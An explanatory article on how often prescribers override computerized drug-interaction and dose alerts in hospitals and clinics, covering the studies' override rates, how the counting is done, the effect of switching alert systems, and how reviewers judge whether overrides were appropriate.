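# How Often Prescribers Override Computer Warnings About Drug Doses and Interactions, and What That Shows About Attention to Automated Checks

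## What happens when an order sets off a dose or interaction alert?

Clinicians use computerized prescriber order entry (CPOE) software to enter drug orders and other orders directly, instead of writing them on paper or phoning them in. Most of these systems check each drug order against stored rules about possible hazards. When an order matches a rule, the software displays an alert, a short message about the hazard. A drug-drug interaction alert warns that a drug may harm the patient when combined with another that is being ordered or is already in use. A dose alert warns that a dose, its frequency or the daily total is outside a stored range. Prescribers dismiss most of the alerts they see. Researchers disagree about how much of this happens because too many alerts wear down prescribers' attention, and how much because most alerts are not worth acting on.

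The alerts exist to prevent adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by drugs. Some are unforeseeable, such as a first allergic reaction to a well-chosen antibiotic. Others result from medication errors. An error that could have caused injury but did not is called a potential adverse drug event. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that adverse drug events make up 39 percent of all adverse events among hospital inpatients. Ordering is an obvious place to look for the preventable ones, because about half of medication errors arose at that stage in two hospital studies, one of adults and one of children, cited by David Bates of Harvard Medical School.

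In the 1990s and early 2000s, a few hospitals wrote their own ordering software and tailored the alerts to their patients. A 2009 US law then offered money to hospitals and practices that adopted certified electronic records, and the payment rules later required drug-interaction checks. AHRQ reports that the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with such records rose from 59 to 97 percent between 2013 and 2014. Most alerting software now comes from vendors and is less tailored to any one hospital.

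### From order to message

Suppose a 74-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, because of an irregular heartbeat. She comes into hospital with a urinary infection, and the prescriber selects trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. This combination is a well-known hazard because sulfamethoxazole slows the liver enzyme that clears warfarin from the body. Over several days the warfarin builds up, her blood takes too long to clot, and she may bleed.

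The software already has her age, weight, current drugs and recent laboratory results. When the prescriber picks the antibiotic, the software finds a standard code for it and for each drug on her list, then searches a table of known interactions for any pair of those codes. *OntoPharma*, a decision-support program, does this with the international ATC codes for drugs, and registers an interaction only if the two courses of treatment overlap. The table lists warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as an interacting pair, so an alert appears.

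An interaction alert describes the interaction and the harm it might cause. It often also advises the prescriber to monitor the patient, change a dose or stop one of the drugs, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024). An alert may also have a button for further detail. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes one at University Hospitals Leuven, a Belgian teaching hospital with 1,995 beds, that shows the interaction's mechanism, the risk factors and the literature. Of 173 physicians who answered a survey there, 27 remembered using the button in the previous three months.

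The prescriber can now cancel the antibiotic and choose another, change the order, or go ahead with it unchanged. Cancelling or changing the order in response to the alert counts as acceptance, and going ahead counts as an override. The override rate is the number of overridden alerts divided by the number of alerts shown. These labels describe only what happened to the order. If a prescriber keeps the antibiotic but heeds the warning by booking a clotting test for three days later, the log still records an override.

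### Rules about pairs and rules about amounts

A basic interaction rule needs only two drug names and a severity grade. A hospital can use the grade to decide how prominently the alert appears, but the companies that sell interaction tables have no common scale. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, noted that the US Veterans Affairs system used two grades, "critical" and "significant", while the vendor First DataBank used three. The table that Leuven buys has eight. Companies also grade the same interactions differently. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) compared three databases on 107 interactions in patients taking anticoagulants, which are clot-slowing drugs such as warfarin. Micromedex graded 65 of the interactions major,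 Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17.

A grade for a drug pair also omits much of what determines whether a particular patient is in danger. Phansalkar and colleagues point out that itraconazole, an antifungal drug, interacts with certain acid-suppressing drugs when taken as a capsule but not as a solution. Calcium and similar minerals hinder the absorption of quinolone antibiotics, but a nurse can avoid the problem by giving the mineral and the antibiotic at separate times. A rule based only on drug names raises an alert even when the patient is taking the solution or the nurse has separated the doses.

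Timing is a larger problem at the hospital in Leuven, where the software checks the seven days before and after a new order and shows an alert even if the patient never takes the two drugs together. About half of the hospital's alerts for "very severe" interactions concerned one of the newer oral anticoagulants alongside another anticoagulant. The reason prescribers typed most often was "no concurrent therapy", meaning that they were replacing one drug with the other.

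A dose rule checks an order against limits for a single dose, a daily total or a frequency, which can depend on the patient's age and weight and on the route by which the drug enters the body. One entry in *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals*, for example, limits injections of the antibiotic ceftriaxone to once a day. A patient may get the same ingredient in two forms, so *OntoPharma* adds the doses together where the daily limit does not depend on route. A patient on 1,000 milligrams of injected acetaminophen every eight hours and 500 milligrams by mouth every eight hours gets 4,500 milligrams a day (the paper misprints the sum as 3,500). The program does not count drugs ordered "as needed", so a patient who asks for extra tablets could pass the limit without an alert.

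For children, the limit usually scales with weight. Suppose a table allows 15 milligrams of acetaminophen per kilogram for each dose. For a two-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms, the software calculates a limit of 180 milligrams. An order for 1,800 milligrams, the result of one extra zero, sets off an alert. But the check depends on a correct weight. If somebody reads the scale in pounds and types 26 into a field meant for kilograms, the limit becomes 390 milligrams, and an order for double the proper dose sets off no alert.

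*Using a computerized provider order entry system*, an account of ordering software for children, describes some protection against this. The software requires a dosing weight before it accepts any drug order. It warns the prescriber if the weight is below the 3rd or above the 97th percentile on a growth curve, or if it has changed by about 10 percent since the last entry. A two-year-old weighing 26 kilograms would set off the growth-curve warning. These checks also add to the pop-ups that prescribers see.

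### Why the tables list too much

Most hospitals buy their drug tables rather than write them from scratch. The large commercial tables hold millions of pairs of drug products. According to the trade magazine U.S. Pharmacist, the interactions they list range from life-threatening to minor ones of questionable significance.

Fear of lawsuits explains part of this. A vendor that leaves out an interaction may fear a claim from an injured patient, but one that lists a trivial interaction loses very little, since it is the prescriber who has to read the alert. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, report that lawyers warn vendors about the risk of leaving interactions out, and that vendors write contracts that bar hospitals from altering the severity grades. Yet Ridgely and Greenberg found practically no case law on the subject.

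The evidence is also limited. Vendors on an expert panel told Phansalkar and colleagues that they had little published research for judging how likely an interaction was, so they relied on manufacturers' package inserts, which tend to list too much. An earlier study of interaction alerts for statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, had found that taking dose limits from published research instead of product labels could cut these alerts by 55 percent. Vendors also sell one table to many hospitals and do not control how each hospital records a laboratory value or what its doctors mean by "renal failure", so they write rules for patients in general.

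Hospitals can turn off some of the alerts in the software they buy. The Dutch university hospital in *Physicians' acceptance of pharmacists' interventions in daily hospital practice* turns off those that have no relevance in clinical practice. But choosing which alerts to turn off takes expert time, and hospital safety staff often share the vendors' worry about missing alerts. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who receive or manage alerts of all kinds at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Those on the governing committees said safety leaders feared a missing alert far more than a needless one. The Leapfrog Group's test of ordering software for US hospitals also concentrates on missing alerts. Seven of its eight categories of test order check for alerts that fail to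 appear, and one checks for alerts that should not interrupt.

### How much an alert interrupts

Prescribers must respond to an interruptive alert before they can continue, whereas a passive alert appears on the screen without stopping their work. *A Quality Initiative to Improve Appropriate Medication Dosing in Pediatric Patients* describes a passive dosing alert. When a prescriber ordered any of 31 drugs for a child with obesity, a note beside the order suggested a different weight for calculating the dose. The software selected that weight in advance where possible.

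Some interruptive alerts are soft stops, which the prescriber can override, sometimes only after giving a reason. Others are hard stops, which require the prescriber to change the order or have someone else, perhaps a pharmacist, approve it. The clinicians Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted the degree of interruption to match the danger, and did not object to forceful alerts as such.

Showing alerts differently according to severity is called tiering, and Leuven's system is a fairly clear example. A working group of physicians and pharmacists sorts the more serious interactions in the purchased table into three groups. A very severe interaction produces a soft stop, which the prescriber can override only by typing a reason and confirming it with a password. A severe interaction produces a pop-up that needs no override. All others go into a ribbon bar, which the prescriber can choose to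 check. The hospital's reported override rate therefore covers only the very severe group. Another hospital's rate might cover every pop-up it shows, so the two rates would not measure the same thing.

### After the override

Prescribers' reasons for overriding alerts are short and often hard to interpret. In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007) collected 291,890 overrides of interaction alerts from six Veterans Affairs medical centers, most of them over one year. The software required a typed reason for every critical alert, but in 53 percent of the critical overrides the field was blank, possibly because the software accepted a space as an answer. Pharmacists on the research team judged that only 20 percent of the critical overrides included a reason that would help a colleague decide whether the order was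 safe.

Besides often leaving the reason blank, prescribers commonly entered that the patient had already been taking the combination, that somebody was monitoring the patient, or that they knew about the interaction. A patient who has already taken the combination may still have been harmed by it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that "will monitor as recommended" was also a frequent reason for overriding interaction alerts in primary care. Monitoring can be a good plan for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because a clotting test in the first days of treatment would show the danger in time to lower the warfarin dose. But the software accepts a promise to monitor whether or not anyone orders the test.

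An order can still be stopped or changed after the prescriber overrides an alert. At the Veterans Affairs centers, the order and the typed reason went to a pharmacist, who had to approve the order before the pharmacy dispensed the drug. In the Dutch hospital, pharmacists telephone the prescriber about problems. At Leuven, a pharmacist service with the equivalent of one half-time post reviews overrides of very severe interaction alerts every day except Sunday. Van De Sijpe and colleagues counted 14,320 of these reviews over two years. Pharmacists recommended a change in 453 of them (3.2 percent), and physicians accepted 79.2 percent of the recommendations. Among the overrides involving two anticoagulants, pharmacists found 88 in which the patient did have both drugs on order, and physicians accepted the advice in all 88.

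In a hospital, a nurse then checks the drug, the dose and the patient before giving anything, and may question an order that looks wrong. Some interactions depend entirely on when the patient takes each drug, and the experts Phansalkar and colleagues consulted suggested showing those alerts only to nurses. A patient who collects tablets from a pharmacy usually has no nurse, so the pharmacist is the last professional to check the prescription.

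These later checks catch some mistakes, but they have weaknesses too. Bates notes that studies based on direct observation find many errors when the drug is given. Pharmacists also get many alerts. In *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, which looked at several kinds of alert in a dispensing system, pharmacists overrode a median of two alerts per prescription fill they reviewed, and 89 in one case. The study attributed this partly to habit.

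### Two readings of one number

Prescribers at Leuven overrode 88.2 percent of very severe interaction alerts, which an expert group had picked out as the most serious. They did so by typing a few words and a password. Pharmacists saw no need to act on 96.8 percent of the overrides they reviewed, which suggests that the high override rate was not due to widespread carelessness. Grizzle and colleagues thought it feasible that their prescribers were also usually right to override, but they could not tell because they had no patient records to consult and so many fields were blank.

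Clinicians told Khan and Schnipper that many alerts were irrelevant to the patient in front of them, and that they clicked through alerts without much attention when they were busy. If the irrelevant alerts cause the inattention, that is alert fatigue, and it would make prescribers more likely to miss the few important warnings. The override rate does not show whether this is happening. Suppose prescribers on two wards override nine interaction alerts in ten, but those on one ward dismiss every message unread, while those on the other read each message and dismiss the ones about drugs the patient has already stopped. Telling the wards apart would require checking the patients' records to see, for instance, whether a woman on warfarin ever had her clotting test.

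## How often are alerts overridden?

Prescribers override most interaction alerts in nearly every hospital and clinic that has published a rate. The rates range from about 55 to 98 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences in which alerts researchers counted and how.

Researchers often quote an override rate of 49 to 96 percent, a range that comes from a 2006 review of 17 papers (reprinted in van der Sijs, 2009, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). Only nine of the papers gave figures, and those covered several kinds of alert. The 49 percent is the lowest rate in a five-year record of allergy alerts at a Boston teaching hospital, while the 96 percent is for interaction alerts of medium severity in Boston primary care. The range leaves out two lower figures. Prescribers at one hospital overrode only 27 percent of serious overdose alerts, and those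 in a Montreal study overrode 35 percent of interaction alerts, though the Montreal software put some interactions in a separate "toxicity" category.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2 to 96.2 percent. Override rates ran from 56.3 to 95.6 percent for interaction alerts, 82 to 96.8 percent for dose alerts, and 46 to 95 percent for allergy alerts.

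The lowest rate in the overall range, 46.2 percent, is somewhat uncertain. It is the review's figure for a hospital study by Karen Nanji and colleagues, which covered six kinds of alert. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reported 73.3 percent for what appears to be the same study, counting only allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Poly and colleagues also give two rates, 89.4 and 71.7 percent, for one study of interaction alerts at another teaching hospital.

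### Two averages ten points apart

Two later reviews averaged the override rates for interaction alerts alone. Felisberto and colleagues pooled 16 articles in 2024 and got 90 percent. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed got 79.8 percent in a 2025 preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. Only 25 of their 44 studies reported how often prescribers accepted or overrode alerts, and the individual override rates ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

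The most likely reason for the gap is that the two reviews averaged different studies. Chance explains little of it, because most of these studies are large. For example, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a 326-bed hospital in Medina overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020, or 92.3 percent. With that many alerts, random variation would move the rate by less than one percentage point in either direction, but override rates in the preprint's studies differ by as much as 40 points.

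Close to 100 percent of this variation in override rates is heterogeneity, the statistical term for variation that chance cannot explain. The usual method for pooling such varied results gives every study nearly the same weight, whether it covers a few hundred alerts or 200,000. The average therefore depends heavily on which studies the reviewers include. For example, adding nine studies averaging 62 percent to 16 averaging 90 percent would lower the pooled rate to about 80 percent without any change in prescribers' behavior.

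The preprint's 95 percent confidence interval, 73.0 to 86.7 percent, describes the uncertainty about the average override rate across these studies. It does not mean that most hospitals have a rate in that range, and the rate at the hospital in Medina is outside it.

### Interaction alerts in clinics and hospitals

*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) covered 2,872 clinicians in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania who used the same electronic prescribing system. Between January and September 2006, the system showed them 233,537 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They overrode 90.8 percent of the interaction alerts and 77.0 percent of the allergy alerts. Override rates did not differ significantly between specialties.

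The odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97 percent lower if the patient had already received the drug. For example, if clinicians accepted a quarter of the alerts about drugs new to the patient, they would accept about 1 percent of the alerts about drugs the patient had received before.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a similar gap for a different kind of alert, which warns that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. From 2020 to 2024, prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 of these alerts, or 37 percent. They overrode 60 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 4 percent (37 of 949) when the patient had not.

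Override rates for interaction alerts are often as high in hospitals as in clinics. In *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014) found that physicians overrode 95.1 percent of interaction alerts and 90.9 percent of allergy alerts. ("Meaningful Use" was the US payment program for electronic records.) The rate was high even after intensive efforts to improve a commercial alert system and cut the number of alerts. Rates were similar for senior physicians and residents, and across hospitals.

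Override rates show no clear trend over the years. In the earliest interaction data that Poly and colleagues list, from late 2000, physicians overrode 94.6 percent of alerts, slightly more than in Medina twenty years later. Rates can still change within one institution. At the Boston hospital with the five-year record, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50 to 75 percent.

Override rates can also differ between departments. One study in the same review found that physicians overrode 94 percent of interaction alerts in an emergency department but 57 percent on general wards. Time pressure may be part of the reason. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) give some evidence for this in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, though for clinical reminders rather than warnings about drug orders. They observed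 prescribers on three cardiac wards at a London teaching hospital, where prompts asked them to review an antibiotic or assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Prescribers overrode 80 percent of these prompts during ward rounds and 51 percent at other times. In interviews, doctors said that the junior doctor entering the orders had no time to complete a clot assessment before the round moved to the next patient.

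That study's abstract gives an overall override rate of 69 percent for 199 alerts, but its results describe 77 overrides among 119 alerts, which is 65 percent.

### The most severe interaction alerts

In several studies, prescribers overrode the most severe warnings almost as often as less severe ones. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that clinicians overrode about 90 percent of high-severity interaction alerts and 93 percent of moderate and low-severity ones. High-severity alerts were common, making up 61.6 percent of the interaction alerts. Acceptance varied much more with the classes of drug involved, ranging from 2.2 to 43.1 percent of high-severity alerts.

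Other studies differ on whether prescribers override severe alerts less often. In the Boston primary care study that van der Sijs tabulates, physicians overrode 89 percent of high-severity interaction alerts, 96 percent of medium ones and 85 percent of low ones. At another hospital, prescribers overrode 85 percent of high-severity interaction alerts and 93 percent of low-severity ones. At Leuven, where a local panel defined the "very severe" group, prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of the alerts in that group.

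The lowest of these override rates for severe interactions was 57 percent, at a Boston teaching hospital that tracked alerts for just seven life-threatening interactions over six months. That is well below the rates for purchased interaction tables, in which most entries can carry a high severity grade.

### Dose alerts

Fewer studies report a separate rate for dose alerts. Three such studies in Poly and colleagues' review took place in intensive care, where prescribers overrode about 82, 93 and 96.8 percent of these alerts. In a fourth, at an academic medical center, prescribers overrode 92.1 percent. In Rotterdam, van der Sijs found that residents on two internal medicine wards overrode 24 of 27 overdose alerts, compared with 96 of 98 interaction alerts. One of the three overdose alerts they heeded was for acetaminophen that had been ordered twice.

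Some hospitals have had much lower override rates. Prescribers at one hospital overrode 27 percent of serious overdose alerts, according to a 2000 study of 87,789 orders. They overrode 53 percent of less serious overdose alerts and 85 percent of serious interaction alerts. More recently, a specialist hospital used software that sorts its messages about prescriptions into three levels. Most messages about a wrong dose or frequency were at the middle level, and *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that 54.2 percent of middle-level messages stopped the prescription.

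One possible reason for the lower rates is that an alert about a large overdose can reveal a slip, such as an extra zero, which the prescriber can correct by changing one number. Resolving an interaction may require switching to a different drug. This would not explain the high rates in intensive care, where the stored dose ranges may fit the patients poorly, or the alerts may concern smaller departures from those ranges.

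None of these dose figures is specific to children. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes children's prescribing software designed to make dose alerts harder to dismiss. A prescriber who enters a dose outside the permitted range must type exactly the same dose again before the order can proceed. The designers preferred this to asking for a reason, because a prescriber might have a good reason for exceeding the range and still mistype the dose. Poly and colleagues list two studies at university children's hospitals, where prescribers overrode 68.7 and 72 percent of interaction alerts.

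### How the count changes the rate

Calculating an override rate requires a count of all the alerts shown, which some software does not keep. The logs at Rotterdam stored an alert only if the prescriber overrode it. Over two years they recorded 74,967 overrides from 371,261 orders, or about one override for every five orders. These logs cannot show what share of alerts prescribers overrode, because they omit the alerts that led prescribers to cancel or change an order. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* has the same limitation because it included only overridden alerts. The study collected 11,350 severe alerts at a medical center in Jeddah, 57 percent of them about interactions and 41 percent about doses.

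To find the missing alerts, van der Sijs had a pharmacy student watch six residents enter orders over five weeks. The residents believed the student was studying how to improve the software. They entered 515 prescriptions, saw 176 alerts about interactions, overdoses and duplicate orders, and overrode 161 of them, or 91 percent. The overrides included all 38 alerts about drugs patients were already taking when admitted.

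Some of these overrides may have followed the alert's advice. For 69 percent of the interaction alerts that the residents overrode, the appropriate response was to monitor a measure such as a laboratory value, blood pressure or the heart's electrical rhythm. Van der Sijs did not check how often the residents monitored these measures.

#### Several alerts for one order

One order can set off several alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that drug orders at a Saudi academic center produced 323 alerts of all kinds per 100 orders for inpatients, compared with 38 for outpatients. Suppose ten orders produce three alerts each, and the prescriber cancels one order because of one of its alerts. The override rate is 90 percent if it is counted by order. If it is counted by alert, the rate is still 90 percent when the software counts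 the cancellation as a response to all three alerts, but 97 percent (29 out of 30) when it counts only the alert that changed the prescriber's mind.

#### The same alert again

Repeated alerts also raise the override rate. A prescriber who accepts an interaction alert usually removes one of the two drugs, so the alert does not come back. Overriding the alert leaves both drugs in place, and it can return with the next order. Suppose ten patients each set off one alert, and the prescriber accepts one and overrides the other nine. If those nine alerts each appear twice more and are overridden every time, the prescriber has overridden alerts for 90 percent of the patients, but the override rate is 27 of 28 alerts, or 96 percent.

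Repeated alerts can greatly increase the number of overrides counted. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) reported 4,566 overridden interaction alerts over three months of 2015 in three intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Counting each alert only once per patient reduced the total to 1,390. Similarly, if a prescriber saw the same alert several times while dealing with one patient in a session, the observers on the English wards counted it once. The prompt about blood clots appeared for every drug the prescriber ordered, so a software log could have given a very different total.

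#### Orders that come back

A prescriber who cancels an order after an alert may place it again shortly afterward. In Rotterdam, one resident cancelled an antibiotic when an alert warned of a dangerous effect on heart rhythm, then ordered it again after checking the patient's electrocardiogram. The alert prompted a useful check, but the patient still received the original drug combination.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, looked for such orders in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital, where alerts were passive. They chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians frequently overrode. The alerts concerned dose for 15 of the drugs, kidney function for four and age for one, so the sample included no interaction alerts. The researchers reviewed patients' records for 382 alerts, of which 200 were logged as overridden and 182 as heeded.

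Park and colleagues counted an alert as overridden if the same patient received an identical prescription within 48 hours. By this rule, physicians overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, or 92.9 percent, including at least 155 of the 182 that looked heeded in the log. In an earlier study that used only the log, the team had found an override rate of 61.9 percent for the department.

The new rule explains only part of the difference between 61.9 and 92.9 percent. The later study deliberately selected alerts with many overrides, and the hospital had changed its drug table in the meantime. The 48-hour rule might also catch some orders that were just the next dose of the same drug. Even so, counting every deleted order as a success can miss most of the overrides among those orders.

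#### Pharmacists' alerts

Some override rates combine prescribers with pharmacists, who see many of the same alerts when they check an order. Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, report that a Canadian hospital's software showed 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and that staff overrode 98 percent of them. This rate is among the highest on record, but it covers all kinds of medication alert, and pharmacists saw the largest share, so it does not show how often prescribers overrode interaction or dose alerts. Alanazi and colleagues excluded pharmacists' alerts from their count in Medina.

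### From a home-built system to a commercial one

Brigham and Women's Hospital has used two alert systems, which allows an unusual comparison within one institution. Over two decades, its pharmacists and physicians built a short list of important drug interactions for software the hospital had written itself. In May 2015, it switched to a commercial record system from Epic, a US company, with an interaction table from First DataBank that the hospital barely customized.

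The old software blocked prescribers from ordering the most dangerous pairs of drugs together. For the middle group, which included warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, prescribers had to give a reason to override the alert. The least severe interactions were displayed without interrupting the prescriber. In the new system, every interaction alert interrupted the prescriber, but none blocked an order, and giving a reason was optional. The old software showed an alert as soon as the prescriber selected a drug, while the new system showed all the alerts together when the prescriber signed the orders, and one click could override them all.

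Wong and colleagues compared October to December 2011 with the same months of 2015 in the three intensive care units. The number of drug orders fell from 42,097 to 36,800, but overrides of four kinds of alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535. Nearly all the increase came from interaction alerts, where overrides rose from 326 to 4,566. The override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9 to 97.0 percent.

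The two rates cover different mixes of interactions because Wong and colleagues counted only alerts that a prescriber could override. These were alerts for the middle group of interactions in the old software, but for every interaction in the new one. Based on the rates, prescribers accepted about 120 interaction alerts in the 2011 period and about 140 in the 2015 period, even though the number they saw had grown about tenfold.

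The hospital's outpatient clinics show the same pattern. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the last six months of the old software with the first six months of Epic. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders, and the override rate rose from 69.3 to 93.8 percent. Prescribers still accepted a similar number of alerts, about 0.6 per 100 orders before the switch and 0.7 after.

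If the new system had only added less important alerts, prescribers should have kept responding to the old ones as before. They did not. Some of the change was inevitable, since they could now override alerts that had been hard stops. With the old software they had accepted all 44 alerts about the antibiotic erythromycin and the cholesterol drug simvastatin, because they had no choice. With Epic they accepted five of 32. But acceptance also fell for pairs in the middle group, which prescribers could override in both systems. Wright and colleagues give these figures for the six most common:

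| Drug pair | Accepted, old software | Accepted, Epic |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram and omeprazole | 212 of 716 (29.6%) | 158 of 1,773 (8.9%) |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | 125 of 608 (20.6%) | 139 of 2,391 (5.8%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | 133 of 419 (31.7%) | 61 of 341 (17.9%) |
| Cyclobenzaprine and tramadol | 99 of 277 (35.7%) | 69 of 567 (12.2%) |
| Levofloxacin and warfarin | 71 of 265 (26.8%) | 16 of 161 (9.9%) |
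| Sildenafil and tamsulosin | 42 of 256 (16.4%) | 20 of 452 (4.4%) |

For amlodipine and simvastatin, the number of alerts shown almost quadrupled, but the number accepted barely changed. The lower acceptance rate for that pair could mean that Epic was showing the alert more often, perhaps including repeats for the same patients. The two warfarin pairs are harder to explain this way, because Epic showed fewer of those alerts than the old software had, and prescribers accepted fewer than half as many. Wright and colleagues thought that the extra alerts had contributed to the overall fall in acceptance, but that changes such as the later timing and the weaker distinction between severe and minor alerts had probably mattered more.

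## How many overrides are mistakes?

Suppose prescribers enter 1,000 drug orders, ten of which would put the patient in real danger. The ordering software shows alerts for nine of those ten, and also for 99 of the 990 harmless orders. It handles 90 percent of each group correctly, but only nine of its 108 alerts, or about 8 percent, point to a real hazard for the patient concerned, because harmless orders far outnumber dangerous ones. This percentage is called the positive predictive value.

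A prescriber who follows all nine true warnings and dismisses all 99 false ones has an override rate of 92 percent. A prescriber who dismisses 92 percent of the alerts at random, without reading them, has the same rate but goes ahead with about eight of the nine dangerous orders.

Researchers have also measured how many overrides are appropriate, meaning that reviewers, using the patient's record and set criteria, judge them clinically justified. The careless prescriber does well on this measure too, because nearly all the alerts were false. About 91 of the careless prescriber's 99 overrides are appropriate, compared with all 99 of the careful prescriber's. The two differ sharply only in how many true warnings they heed, nine for the careful prescriber and about one for the careless one. To measure that, researchers have to review accepted alerts as well as overrides, and most studies review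 only the overrides.

### How many alerts are relevant?

Real positive predictive values can be nearly as low as the invented one. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, examined the alerts for 160 inpatients at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. The software produced 1,799 alerts, more than half of them about interactions and most of the rest about kidney function. Pharmacists checked the 647 that had the top severity grade or concerned duplicate prescriptions. They judged that 535 of these were correct about the drugs and that 105 mattered for the patient. The positive predictive value was therefore about 16 percent, and a prescriber who heeded exactly those 105 alerts would have overridden the other 84 percent.

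Candesartan, a blood pressure drug, and spironolactone, a diuretic, can together raise blood potassium to a dangerous level, so an alert about the pair is correct. The pharmacists still counted it as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. A stricter reviewer might object that the potassium could rise over the following days. The share of correct alerts that were relevant also depended on the patients on a ward, and ranged from 9.1 to 40.9 percent across the four departments.

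The Erlangen pharmacists also found many problems without the software. Alerts prompted only 86 of their 244 interventions on ward rounds. Some of the other 158 may have concerned matters the software was never meant to check, but it is probably optimistic to assume that software catches nine hazards in ten.

Park and colleagues judged both the 382 Seoul alerts, most of which were about doses, and the physicians' responses to them. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse found that 28 of the alerts (7.3 percent) were relevant to the patient. Physicians had heeded 13 of these and overridden 15. They had also overridden 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts.

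Physicians heeded 27 alerts, 13 of them relevant. If they had picked 27 at random, they would have heeded about two of the 28 relevant alerts, so they seem to have told relevant alerts from irrelevant ones to some extent. They still missed more than half of the relevant alerts, even though 96 percent of their overrides were justified. They also made mistakes by heeding alerts, since the reviewers judged that they responded wrongly to eight of the 14 irrelevant alerts they heeded.

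The method may make the physicians look more discerning than they were. An alert counted as relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and helped the physician with the order. Alerts that physicians heeded were therefore more likely to count as relevant than alerts they ignored. The 7.3 percent may also be unusually low, because the sample consisted of frequently overridden alerts.

### How reviewers judge an override

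Hospitals log too many overrides for anyone to read every patient's record, so researchers draw a sample, write criteria for each kind of alert, and usually have two people apply them. Cho, Slight and colleagues did this for kidney-function alerts in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014). These alerts warn that a patient's kidneys may be too weak for a drug or its dose. The alerts they studied came from 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. The reviewers checked six months of laboratory results to see whether the patient's kidney function was reduced, searched the notes for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason, and checked whether the prescriber had already tried a substitute drug. They judged 85 of 289 overrides (29.4 percent) appropriate. In most of those 85, kidney function had dipped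 only temporarily or was close to the alert threshold.

Studies usually report how well reviewers agreed as a kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each approve 90 percent of overrides, they will agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 95 percent, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

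In their review, Poly and colleagues found kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 and called them excellent. Kappas were lower in some other studies. In Seoul, kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the physician had responded properly. Even a high kappa shows only that reviewers applied the same criteria consistently. Cho and colleagues revised their criteria until the team agreed on more than 90 percent of a trial sample of 50 overrides, and then reached a kappa of 0.93. Another team could agree just as well using different criteria and judge the same overrides differently.

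#### Which overrides get into the sample

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the study of interaction alerts in Boston-area primary care, sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 338 of these 496 overrides appropriate, or 68 percent. If the heaviest overriders are less careful than their colleagues, the share of appropriate overrides among all prescribers would be higher. Cho and colleagues compared the most frequent overriders with other prescribers on kidney-function alerts and found little difference, with 28.4 percent of overrides appropriate in the first group and 31.6 percent in the second. Their reviewers knew they might be judging frequent overriders but did not know how often each prescriber overrode alerts.

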